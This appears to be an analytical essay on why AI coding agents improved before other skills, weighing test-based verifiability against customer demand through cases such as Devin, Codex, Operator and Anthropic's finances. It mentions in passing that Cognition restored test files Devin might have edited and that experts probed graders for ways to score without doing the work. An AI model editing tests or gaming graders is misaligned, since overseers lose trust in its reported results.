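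Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes how the company tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 issues, with up to 45 minutes for each. Cognition then restored any test files that Devin might have edited and ran the official tests, which 79 of the patches passed. Of the successful attempts, 72% took more than ten minutes, which Cognition saw as a sign that trying, failing and correcting helped. In one example, Devin followed a mistaken suggestion in the bug report, then ran the code and fixed the resulting errors. When Cognition showed Devin the final tests in advance, it solved 23 of 100 sampled issues.

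The earlier systems wrote a patch in one go without running code, so they could not do any of this. Cognition acknowledged that the comparison was not strict. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from a good harness around an existing model, with the agent using test results while it worked rather than being trained on them beforehand.

Neither the launch post nor the technical report describes Cognition training a model. The Decoder noted at the time that the company had revealed little about Devin's architecture or the models it used. The first clear reference to training is in Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents*, from September 2024. Cognition tested o1 in a simplified version of Devin because the production version used "models post-trained on proprietary data". Post-training is any training that follows next-word prediction, including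 imitation and reinforcement learning, so the phrase does not show which method Cognition used. Cognition also used other companies' models. The *Devin* entry in the AI Agent Index, a project at MIT, lists Devin's models as variable and names o1 among them.

Cognition's reinforcement learning is much better documented from 2025 onwards. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes a talk in which the company's research lead described four training runs. In the first, a few interns used 32 processors to train Kevin-32B to rewrite code so that it ran faster on graphics chips. They chose the problem because it was narrow and easy to check. The next model, SWE-grep, searched a codebase for the files relevant to a question, and the grader compared its answer with a known list. The talk then covered SWE-1.6 and SWE-1.7, which handle whole software tasks.

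The company moved from the tasks that were easiest to grade to the hardest, which seems to fit the claim that labs trained skills in that order. But the early tasks were also smaller, and a team with 32 processors would probably have started with small tasks however they were graded. The releases also followed this order less closely than the talk suggested. SWE-grep came out on 16 October 2025, and SWE-1.5, a model for whole tasks, came out only 13 days later.

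For SWE-1.5, Cognition took a freely available model and trained it with reinforcement learning inside its own harness. Teo, Jha and colleagues wrote in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that while working on Devin they had often wished to develop the model and the harness together, and were "finally able" to. This suggests that for its first year and a half Devin depended on models that Cognition could adapt but not fully shape. Many of the new training environments graded work with ordinary tests, rubrics (written lists of criteria) for code quality, and an agent that opened the finished program in a browser and tried its features. Human experts also tested these graders by looking for ways to score well without doing the work.

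Some software work remained hard to train for. *Cognition's Walden Yan on building Devin* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a short write-up of an interview, reports that coding agents still had trouble with live systems in June 2025. Real-time data and real customers' behaviour are hard to simulate, so models had had little practice at debugging software in use. If that is right, agents learned to repair a saved copy of a project before a running service, and the order claim also holds within software engineering.

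### Codex-1

OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021 for a model that completed lines of code and powered GitHub Copilot. The Codex agent it released in May 2025 has little in common with that model except the name. Wang describes codex-1, the model behind the agent, as o3, OpenAI's main reasoning model at the time, with additional reinforcement learning.

The models needed the extra training because their success in contests had not fully carried over to ordinary programming work. Wang, a former competitive programmer, said the reasoning models beat nearly everyone at OpenAI in contests but weren't good at writing code that a team would accept into its project. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, compared them to a precocious graduate who had never worked on a team. He said the step from o3 to codex-1 was like the first three years in a job, when a programmer learns to match the style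 of existing code, test changes properly and describe them clearly to colleagues.

OpenAI's stated goals in training codex-1 were for the model to run tests repeatedly until they passed, follow instructions precisely, and write code that resembles what people write and prefer to see in pull requests. In an addendum to its safety report on o3, OpenAI (2025) adds that it trained Codex to cite files and terminal logs as evidence for its account of its work. A test suite can check whether code passes the tests, but not whether a patch suits a team's taste. OpenAI does not explain how it scored style. It could have used human comparisons, a learned reward model or rubrics, any of which would make the reward depend partly on opinion. Codex-1 is therefore good evidence that labs trained agents on real repositories with tests, but it gives little reason to think that tests alone were enough.

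Some code also lacked tests. Embiricos once showed Wang the code of his former start-up, which OpenAI had acquired, as a possible training environment, but it had no unit tests. The Codex team had to create realistic environments during training, and it later ran users' tasks on the same container system. Suitable environments and tests remained scarce well after codex-1. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the recent progress in coding agents to reinforcement learning but says that a scarcity of large task collections with reproducible environments and reliable tests holds it back.

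### Claude Code

Anthropic has said less about how it trains models for coding. It released Claude Code as a limited research preview in February 2025, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes the tool's purpose as learning how developers use Claude for coding, to improve future models. The company planned to make tool calls more reliable and to support long-running commands.

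In the same announcement, Anthropic says it optimized its reasoning models somewhat less for contest problems and more for the work businesses give them. Anthropic does not name the training tasks or their graders. It reports that the model had the best results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and on TAU-bench, which tests agents on tasks that involve both tools and conversations with users.

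Teo and colleagues cite Sonnet in Claude Code as an example of a model tuned for a particular harness, though they work for a competitor and may be inferring this from the model's behaviour. They don't say when the tuning took place. According to Anthropic, programmers had favoured Sonnet models since June 2024, so the company's work on coding must have started well before Claude Code appeared.

### Why browsing agents came before Codex

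OpenAI released Operator, an agent that shops and fills in forms on the web, in January 2025. Deep Research, which reads many websites and writes a report with citations, followed about two weeks later. Codex, a coding agent, came in May. If labs had trained skills strictly in order of how easily they could check the results, Codex would have come first.

The problem is worse if we compare training dates instead of launch dates. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, recorded in February 2025, Isa Fulford said work on Deep Research began about a year earlier, when OpenAI's new training methods were working well in mathematics and science and her team decided to try them on browsing. That was several months before o1 came out and more than a year before codex-1 did. OpenAI has not said when it began training codex-1, but it built the model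 on o3, so the final stage of training must have come after work on Deep Research began.

OpenAI had already worked on coding by the time it released o1-mini, a smaller version of o1 that it described as particularly effective at coding. It seems to have trained models first for contest programming, then for web research, and then to work as agents in repositories. Coding therefore came before browsing only if short, self-contained programs count.

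Deep Research fits the order claim better once its graders are considered. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training tasks that included both questions with known correct answers and open-ended tasks with rubrics. A reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric. Finding an obscure fact can take hours of searching, but a grader that has the answer can check a response in a moment. OpenAI could therefore train much of the searching, reading and changing of plans on questions with short answers, even though users would ask for long reports. The rubrics still count against a strict version of the claim, because they made a model's judgement part of the reward from the start.

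OpenAI also chose browsing for reasons unrelated to grading. According to Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, an AI-written summary of a talk, Fulford's team liked browsing because people in nearly every profession do research online, and because an agent that only reads can do less harm than one that acts.

Operator is a harder case because OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) doesn't specify what produced the reward in the model's reinforcement learning. According to the card, the model first learned to read a screen and click accurately from examples, including people's demonstrations of tasks on a computer. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and cope with surprises.

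The project's history goes back further than that of any coding agent described here. OpenAI released Universe, a set of training environments, in 2016 and published a paper called *World of Bits* in 2017, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. *World of Bits* applied imitation and reinforcement learning to tasks on web pages and concluded that performance remained far below that of humans. The rewards for those tasks existed years before anyone trained a language model to fix bugs in a repository. Cases like this, in which a skill had a grader early but became useful late, are the hardest to explain with the order claim.

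Casey Chu, who worked on Operator, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that a model has to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning can help. This is because, under group scoring, a model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts fail. Chu said the team took two or three years to get a model that understood web pages well enough, and guessed that the computing power and data behind the training had grown about 100,000-fold since 2017.

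Language models had a head start in code because they had been trained on so much of it. They had no comparable preparation for finding a button on a screenshot. The order in which skills became good enough to use therefore depended on what a model could already do as well as on what a grader could check. The theory that labs started with checkable tasks does not account for these differences in starting ability.

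### A launch is not a success

Operator also shows that a launch date is a poor measure of ability. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model behind it completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of work on full desktop systems, where people complete 72.4%. On WebArena, which uses copies of shopping sites, forums and similar pages, it completed 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people. Its reliability varied greatly between tasks. It entered a shopping list into a to-do app in all ten attempts, but found a house that met a buyer's detailed requirements in only three of ten.

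Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical requests and counted 13 harmful errors, five of them hard or impossible to undo, such as an email sent to the wrong person. A coding agent's mistakes usually do less harm, because it works on a copy of the project and a person can reject the patch.

Training Operator to use a mouse had not made it a better programmer, and it was also surprisingly bad at work that suits a terminal. In a test of whether it could act independently, it created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, while GPT-4o, the model it was built on, succeeded in 86%. Operator misread long strings of random characters on the screen when it could have copied them or sent them to a file.

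Operator's weak results alone shouldn't rule out its launch, because Devin's 13.86% was also low. A fairer test is which agents people found worth using some months later. By the summer of 2025, TechCrunch judged that agents worked best in well-defined, verifiable fields such as coding, and that coding tools were among the first agents people would pay for. Its reporter found general-purpose agents slow and error-prone at online shopping and finding long-term parking. Lightman attributed agents' weakness at subjective tasks to a lack of suitable training data and said OpenAI had some leads on how to train for them.

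In July 2025, OpenAI combined its Deep Research and Operator agents into ChatGPT agent, which has a text browser, a visual browser and a terminal on one virtual computer. The two teams built it together, after working separately with about four researchers on one and six to eight on the other. Edward Sun, one of its researchers, said that they used the same technique as for o1. They gave the model hard tasks, let it work out which tools to use, and rewarded it for finishing correctly and efficiently. They specifically targeted office work, especially slides, spreadsheets and data analysis.

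Sun's rule was that a model will reliably improve at a task "as long as you can grade this task". This is close to Wei's law, but a grader in Sun's sense can be any procedure that tells good work from bad. The team ran hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, all visiting the internet, and training sometimes failed. Chu mentioned websites that went down or hit their capacity limits. A code repository in a container does not have this problem, because it is the same on every attempt. For agents that use the live web, Karpathy's requirement that an environment be resettable seems to have been at least as hard to meet as his requirement that it be rewardable.

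### Coding and computer use since then

Coding agents have improved greatly since Devin's launch. According to a post collected by Backlist, scores on SWE-bench rose from Devin's 13% in 2024 to above 75% after "two short years of RL". This comparison probably exaggerates the gain, because most developers had by then switched from the full SWE-bench to the cleaner SWE-bench Verified, and that change alone had doubled GPT-4o's score. Even so, the switch cannot explain most of the rise.

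SWE-bench has also become less useful for telling good agents apart. Cognition stopped reporting its results in 2024 because it found them a poor guide to how an agent performs in practice, though Teo and colleagues later reported SWE-1.5's results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. In 2026, according to ZenML's summary, SWE-1.7 matched the leading models on that benchmark at a much lower cost. Reinforcement learning was still producing large gains. In a single training run, SWE-1.6 went from solving 52% of Cognition's own checkable software tasks to 68%, and learned to write about twice as much reasoning before acting.

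Computer use was improving quickly too. Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld, up from 22.0% for the best earlier system. OpenAI later replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, and by July 2025 Chu considered the agent much more accurate at clicking and filling in forms, although it still had trouble choosing a date from a calendar. These results are from 2025, so much of the gap between them and a 2026 coding score is due to the difference in dates.

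Even scores from the same month are hard to compare, because the human baselines on SWE-bench and OSWorld differ. Every SWE-bench issue has a repair that a programmer wrote and that passes the tests, so in a sense people score 100%. On OSWorld, people score 72.4%. An agent that scored 75% on both would fail to fix a quarter of the issues that programmers had fixed, but it would beat the human average on OSWorld. A shrinking gap between the two scores would therefore understate how far computer use had caught up with software engineering.

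The evidence that coding was ahead of computer use is strongest for the first half of 2025, when Operator did about half as well as people on desktop tasks and programmers were already paying for coding agents. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had not expected a dramatic difference between the two skills. If computer use has since caught up, the early lead may have come from labs putting people and money into coding first, and from the years it took to teach models to read a screen. A lasting lead despite comparable effort would be better evidence that software's ready-made tests gave it an advantage that other work could not easily match.

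## Customer demand and the other explanations

Labs put people and money into coding before most other office skills, and the simplest explanation would be that customers paid for it. Programmers' time is expensive, their employers readily buy software tools, and a lab with limited researchers and processors has to choose which skills to train first. On this view, the tests in public repositories made the work easier, but labs would have pursued programming anyway and built whatever graders they lacked.

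### What businesses paid for

Anthropic is the most useful company to examine because it sells mainly to businesses and published its accounts in October 2026 in its S-1, the filing that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The annual figures below come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The quarterly figures come from Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), which took its third-quarter figures from press reports.

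| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |

Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with attracting its business customers. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. A typical group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as the year before.

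These totals cover every use of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that use it to write software and handle office work, but doesn't separate the two. Figures for coding alone come from company statements and are annualized, which means they project a recent period's sales over a full year. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) put Claude Code's annualized sales above $200 million in July 2025. The Russian site vc.ru reported that they had passed $1 billion by December, and an analyst note from PitchBook (2026) gave $2.5 billion.

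The July figure was only about 7% of Anthropic's total revenue, which Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025) put at $3 billion a year at the end of May. But Claude Code's sales exclude much of Anthropic's coding business. The code editor Cursor also runs on Anthropic's models, and its annualized revenue grew tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025.

Surveys of buyers give a similar picture. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, asked 495 American business decision-makers about their spending on language models. The survey put Anthropic's share at 40% of the whole market and 54% of the market for coding. The coding figure describes which supplier businesses chose for coding, not how much of their money went to coding. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*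 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) also reports that five unnamed customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The timing weakens the demand explanation. Programmers already favoured Anthropic's Sonnet models in June 2024, so the company must have decided to work on coding when its yearly revenue was in the tens or low hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost all the revenue in the table came later. Labs could have foreseen it, because GitHub had been selling Copilot subscriptions since 2022 and Cursor's revenue was already running at about $50 million a year in late 2024. But if demand guided the first training decisions, it was mostly demand that labs expected rather than demand they already had.

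### Two labs with access to the same tests

The changes labs made with customers in mind are better evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote that it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and shifted its focus to tasks closer to how businesses use language models. Unlike a contest problem, a business's codebase comes with vague requests, partial tests and unwritten conventions. If ease of checking had been the only consideration, Anthropic would have had little reason to make this shift.

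The move was limited, however, since Anthropic still reported its results on SWE-bench Verified. The company went from tasks with very clean checks to tasks with messier ones, and much of the new work still had some kind of check.

OpenAI made the same change later, as its president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026). Brockman said that OpenAI had always had the best results in programming contests, but that its models had never seen a real codebase, "which is messy and not quite as pristine". Around the middle of 2025, the company assigned a team to list what the training lacked and build environments that included it, even users who interrupt the model in odd ways. Brockman conceded that OpenAI had been behind in this but said it had since caught up.

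Differences in customers, rather than in verifiability, can explain why Anthropic turned to business code before OpenAI, since both companies could have used the same public repositories and tests. In 2025, Mediafax described OpenAI as focused on consumers through ChatGPT and Anthropic as focused on businesses, with Claude's chatbot getting about 2% of ChatGPT's traffic. Brockman's account suggests that competition also mattered, since OpenAI acted after a rival had got ahead.

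### Karpathy's combination

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy gave both explanations in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's free voice mode, which stumbles over simple questions, with its best paid Codex model, which can work for an hour and restructure an entire codebase. He wrote that areas such as code have progressed rapidly because they have rewards that a program can verify, such as whether unit tests pass. He added that these areas are also worth more to businesses, so "the biggest fraction of the team" works on improving them.

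Willison points out that the voice mode's stated knowledge cutoff is April 2024, which suggests a model from the GPT-4o period. The contrast is therefore partly between an old model and a new one, so it supports the point about where a company spends its effort better than the point about rewards.

Later that month Karpathy spoke at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. In the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he explains the uneven abilities of language models as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He says that labs build more training environments for skills with high economic value, and that they have probably left out many checkable ones because the skills would be of little use. A written version appeared in Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*. An AI model wrote that summary from the talk and from his earlier posts, and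 Karpathy read it before publishing it. It contains what it calls a rough formula:

$$\text{capability spike} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

Training attention is how much a lab emphasizes a task when it chooses data and environments. Data coverage is how well the training data represents the task. Nobody has given these quantities units or measured them, so the formula only summarizes the view that a skill needs all four and that a very low value for one can cancel high values for the others.

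Scarce computing power limits how many things a lab can focus on. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had given up its video generation product because the models behind it were built differently from the GPT series, and the company lacked the resources to develop both for products. Its top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and it expected to have too little computing power even for those two.

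### Public code

A third explanation is the amount of code on the internet. In an October 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said he had tried coding agents on nanochat, his compact program for training a small chatbot, and found them of no net help. They did well on boilerplate, the standard code that thousands of projects share. On nanochat they kept misreading his code because they had learned the usual way of doing things. A computer can run both kinds of code, so the difference more likely comes from the number of examples than from the quality of the checks.

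The supply of examples can't explain the later gains, though. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They attribute 18 months of improvement to training after the main stage of next-word prediction, chiefly to more reinforcement learning. OpenAI also feeds data from its training tasks back into an intermediate stage, so the effect of reinforcement learning can't be perfectly separated from that of added examples. But the base model had learned from the same stock of public code throughout.

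Public code also provides the graders. Kourabi and Patel describe how the SWE-rebench project filtered about 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories in much the same way as SWE-bench, which left 21,336 usable tasks, under 5% of the total. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. In software, then, data coverage and verifiability both come largely from public code. Courts have published millions of legal opinions that a model can imitate, but those opinions don't include tests for checking whether a new opinion is right.

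### Engineers who use their own product

The people who train coding agents are programmers who use the agents all day. In February 2025, Anthropic said Claude Code was already "indispensable for our team", particularly for debugging and large refactorings, and planned to improve it based on that use. An engineer at a lab immediately sees what is wrong with a clumsy patch and works near the people who can change the training. The lab has to hire a lawyer to get the same feedback on a contract.

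This could explain how labs improved qualities that tests miss, such as code readability, and why they neglected payroll, which follows strict rules but interests few AI researchers. Internal use has since grown large. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that from April 2026 Claude's work inside Anthropic was worth more, at the prices customers pay, than the company spent on staff, excluding pay in shares.

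But figures from 2026 don't show that staff use came first, because engineers began to rely on the agents this heavily after the agents had become good. Labs also employ recruiters, accountants and lawyers, who would have liked help too. Brockman mentions a member of OpenAI's communications team who connected Codex to Slack and email to go through feedback, so an agent built for programmers reached other staff later. The explanation is more plausible if it concerns the researchers who design the training rather than all staff.

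### Mistakes that can be undone

Version control saves earlier versions of a program, so a programmer can discard an agent's bad patch in seconds. A wrong email or a bad purchase is harder to undo. OpenAI had found several errors of that kind when it tested Operator, and businesses had good reason to try agents first on work where mistakes do little harm.

This advantage ends once the software is in use. Karpathy described an agent that built the payment system for MenuGen, his app that illustrates restaurant menus. The system matched purchases to user accounts by email address, so customers who signed in with one address and paid with another would not have received what they bought. A reviewer can fix such an error for free before release, but afterwards it costs customers money.

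Reversibility explains sales and releases better than it explains training, because during training an agent works in a container or on a copied website, where even a disastrous purchase harms nobody. However, the saved copy that lets a programmer undo a mistake also lets a trainer start the next attempt from the same state. Since saved copies allow both safe use and repeatable practice in software, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

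### The wish to automate AI research

Labs have a reason to train coding agents that has little to do with outside customers. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and processing data, so a lab with a better coding agent can build its next model faster. Kourabi and Patel write that every lab is pursuing automated AI research. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

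Anthropic's filing calls the process "closing the loop". According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Claude already helps with experiments, training data, evaluations and safety audits, and in September 2026 it wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code, although the filing doesn't define a contribution. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads closing the loop as the core of the business plan, since the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The filing was written for prospective investors in 2026, so it doesn't show how much the same aim influenced decisions two or three years earlier.

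METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes the main conclusions. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models "on well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9. METR thought AI's help with the research had probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

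The claim is limited to "well-specified" tasks. METR cautioned that the index measures easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An index made up mostly of such tasks cannot show whether other skills improved more slowly.

Two weeks later, METR looked at some of those other skills in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's usual collection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some other capabilities were still improving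 exponentially.

The contrast is informative because a lab that wants to automate AI research needs an agent that can choose and design experiments at least as much as one that can code them. Agents already do research-like work when the result can be scored with a number. Willison describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a version of Karpathy's autoresearch, a system in which an agent runs experiment after experiment. The agent tried about 120 changes to a 20-year-old piece of software, checked them with 974 unit tests and a speed measurement, and made it 53% faster on benchmarks. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether a new evaluation is worth running.

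Verifiability may not explain the whole difference. Two tasks are a small sample, and designing a good evaluation may be harder than most coding. AI measurement also favours checkable work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them. That selection would make coding ability look greater than it is in daily work. Using data from inside OpenAI, Naam finds that the length of real tasks the company's agents complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the best-known forecasts implied.

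### Comparing fields that have only one advantage

Software has paying customers, good checks, plenty of examples and enthusiastic researchers, so its success is compatible with every explanation. Other fields have only some of these advantages.

| | Strong automatic checks | Weak automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| **High demand** | Software repair, payroll | Legal drafting, travel booking |
| **Little direct demand** | Chess, formal proof | Scoring philosophical arguments |

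Clients pay lawyers very well to draft contracts, but labs did not train legal agents as early and as hard as coding agents, so demand alone does not explain the order. A program can confirm that a draft contains the required clauses, but it may take a dispute years later to show whether a clause protects the client. Kourabi and Patel describe how specialized environments for professions came after mathematics and code, with lawyers hired to define the legal tasks and experts writing the grading criteria.

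Models have still become good at some work that can't be checked automatically. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's on more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that the best model, GPT-5.2, matched or beat the professional about 71% of the time. This is evidence against any claim that models need automatic checks to gain useful professional skills. It is weaker evidence about agents, because in each task the model is given the documents and has to produce a finished product, while a coding agent has to locate the problem itself.

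Travel booking fits its place in the table less neatly. A program can check whether an agent bought the right ticket, but not so easily whether the traveller would have preferred another. The larger difficulties have been that live websites don't reset and that their owners can block agents, as Amazon has done to ChatGPT's. Labs can avoid the reset problem by paying for copies of websites, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Strong demand can therefore move a field from the right-hand column to the left. Demand for travel agents may also be wide but worth little per task, because travellers pay little for help with a single booking.

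Chess has always had a perfect check, since the rules determine who won, and a program can restart the game any number of times. Karpathy recalls that language models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He had read that OpenAI had added a huge number of chess games to the training data, though many people attributed the improvement to general progress. If that is right, the gain came from someone's decision to add more examples for next-word prediction, which involves no reward.

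Payroll is similar to software engineering in customer demand and in how checkable the work is in principle, but agentic payroll skills came later, so neither factor explains the delay. The delay may be due to the lack of a public archive of payroll tasks with known answers, researchers' lack of interest in payroll, or both.

### Computer-checked mathematics

Formal proof is the best case for verifiability. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Software tests sample a program's behaviour and can miss faults, but Lean accepts a proof only if the whole argument is valid. A person still has to check that the statement being proved is the intended one. Lean is as useful for checking proofs after training as during it, because the model's users can run it too.

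On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the language's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, examined the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most and found that 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

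Pure mathematics is among the fields where AI advanced furthest, but customers did not pay for this progress directly, since few businesses have a use for a new theorem. We would expect mathematics to rank near the top if progress depended on whether results can be checked, but not if it depended only on sales.

Defenders of the demand explanation can reply that labs wanted these results for other reasons. A famous proof is good advertising for a model that writes business software. Researchers also admire mathematics, as Sholto Douglas of Anthropic admitted in 2025. Success then leads labs to put in more effort. Brockman told Kantrowitz that an OpenAI model had solved a physicist's long-standing problem in 12 hours, and said that after such a result "you have to double down, you have to triple down".

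Mathematics and coding also overlap. Lean is a programming language, so training that makes a model better at large software projects probably helps it write long formal proofs. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI's gold-medal model was a version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a coding model, and that it benefited from large amounts of both mathematics and code data. Customers who paid for coding agents may therefore have financed the proofs too, although they didn't want them.

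The replies have force, but they change the demand explanation from a claim about what customers buy to a claim about whatever labs care about. The broader claim can fit any result unless somebody measures a lab's interest separately, for instance by the staff and computing power it assigns to a field. Prestige isn't unique to mathematics either. A lab whose model wrote a great novel or settled an old question in philosophy would win plenty of admiration, yet neither fiction nor philosophy has seen a comparable wave. Unlike those fields, mathematics has a way to reject bad attempts automatically, millions of times over.

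### Customers buy what already works

Revenue can be a result of ability as well as a cause of it. In February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". Anthropic earned more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. Growth slowed to about 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users who disliked several of that year's Claude models and to a strong rival from OpenAI, while Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand was nearing saturation. If Mowshowitz is right, spending responds to product quality within months.

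Better tools can create demand that nobody had before. In June 2026, Karpathy said that he wanted more software as it became easier to get, including custom dashboards, single-use apps and test suites ten times as large. He compared this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that when people can use a resource more efficiently, they may use more of it. A survey taken after such a change will show strong demand for coding, but that demand cannot have caused the training that came before it.

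One way around the problem is to measure demand by what employers paid people to do before AI could do it. Software ranks high on that measure, but so do law, medicine, accounting and sales. Demand can therefore explain why labs chose programming over chess, but it does much less to explain why they chose programming over law.

Copilot also complicates the verifiability account. GitHub was selling it years before labs trained agents on repositories with tests, and its model had learned from public code, so the first customers for AI-written code were paying for what imitation had achieved. Their purchases showed labs that a market existed. Tests later gave labs a way to go beyond imitation, and the better agents brought in more money for training. A cycle like this can turn a modest early advantage into a large lead, so the size of the lead is weak evidence of the size of the original advantage.

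### What "more than demand" can mean

If the causes behind the rise of coding agents multiply together, as in Karpathy's rough formula, there is no single answer to whether verifiability explains more of the rise than demand does. Suppose, for illustration, that only these two causes matter and that each field has a score between 0 and 1 for each.

| Field | Checks | Demand | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
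| Software repair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Legal drafting | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Chess | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Software scores four times as high as legal drafting, and the checks account for all of the difference because demand is equal. It scores 6.4 times as high as chess, and demand accounts for more than all of that difference because chess has the better check. Tests therefore mostly explain why AI learned to program before it learned to draft contracts, while customer demand mostly explains why labs worked on code when they could have perfected board games.

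If the scores multiply, a field with no way to grade attempts gets a low score however much customers want the skill. If they were added, enough demand could make up for the missing check, and the field would still get a good agent. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR fits multiplication better, because labs want automated AI research about as much as they want anything. The GDPval results fit multiplication less well, unless experts' written criteria count as a fairly good check.

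Formal proof is hard to explain with the formula as written. It has hardly any ordinary economic value, so the product of the four factors should be small, yet it is among the greatest successes. Karpathy's spoken version avoids this problem by replacing economic value with "labs care", since a lab can care about a theorem for its own reasons. The factors also influence one another. Economic value attracts training attention, and so does a good check, because researchers prefer to work where their methods succeed. Multiplying all four as if they were independent counts some of the same influence twice.

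Among skills that labs want about equally, agents should therefore become reliable sooner at those with better checks. The formula also implies that a better check is worth more where demand is already high. In the illustration, raising the check for legal drafting from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.16 to its product. The same improvement in a field with a demand of 0.1 adds only 0.02, so a lab seeking revenue has good reason to pay for graders in law before poetry.

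## What it costs to make a task checkable

Labs pay for graders in law and many other fields, and by early 2026 the prices were fairly well known. Whether a task is verifiable therefore depends only partly on the task itself. A payroll run has a correct result whether or not anyone has written it down, but a lab can't train on it until somebody has built a payroll system, filled it with employee records and worked out the answer. A lab can buy all of that, and how early it does so depends partly on how the cost compares with that of turning a bug that already has a test into a training task.

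### The market for training tasks

For their Epoch AI study, Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more. Their sources worked at large labs, newer and smaller labs, and start-ups that build environments for both. Labs were first interested in mathematics and code. Their interest in mathematics may since have declined, and one founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other skills less. Code was still in great demand. Much of the new growth was in enterprise workflows, which are routine office procedures such as filing an expense report or updating a customer record.

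One founder expected these workflows to take off in 2026 because labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The founder was selling environments and so had an interest in the forecast, but a supplier is well placed to know what buyers ask for. The labs apparently looked for workflows that had both customer demand and a usable check.

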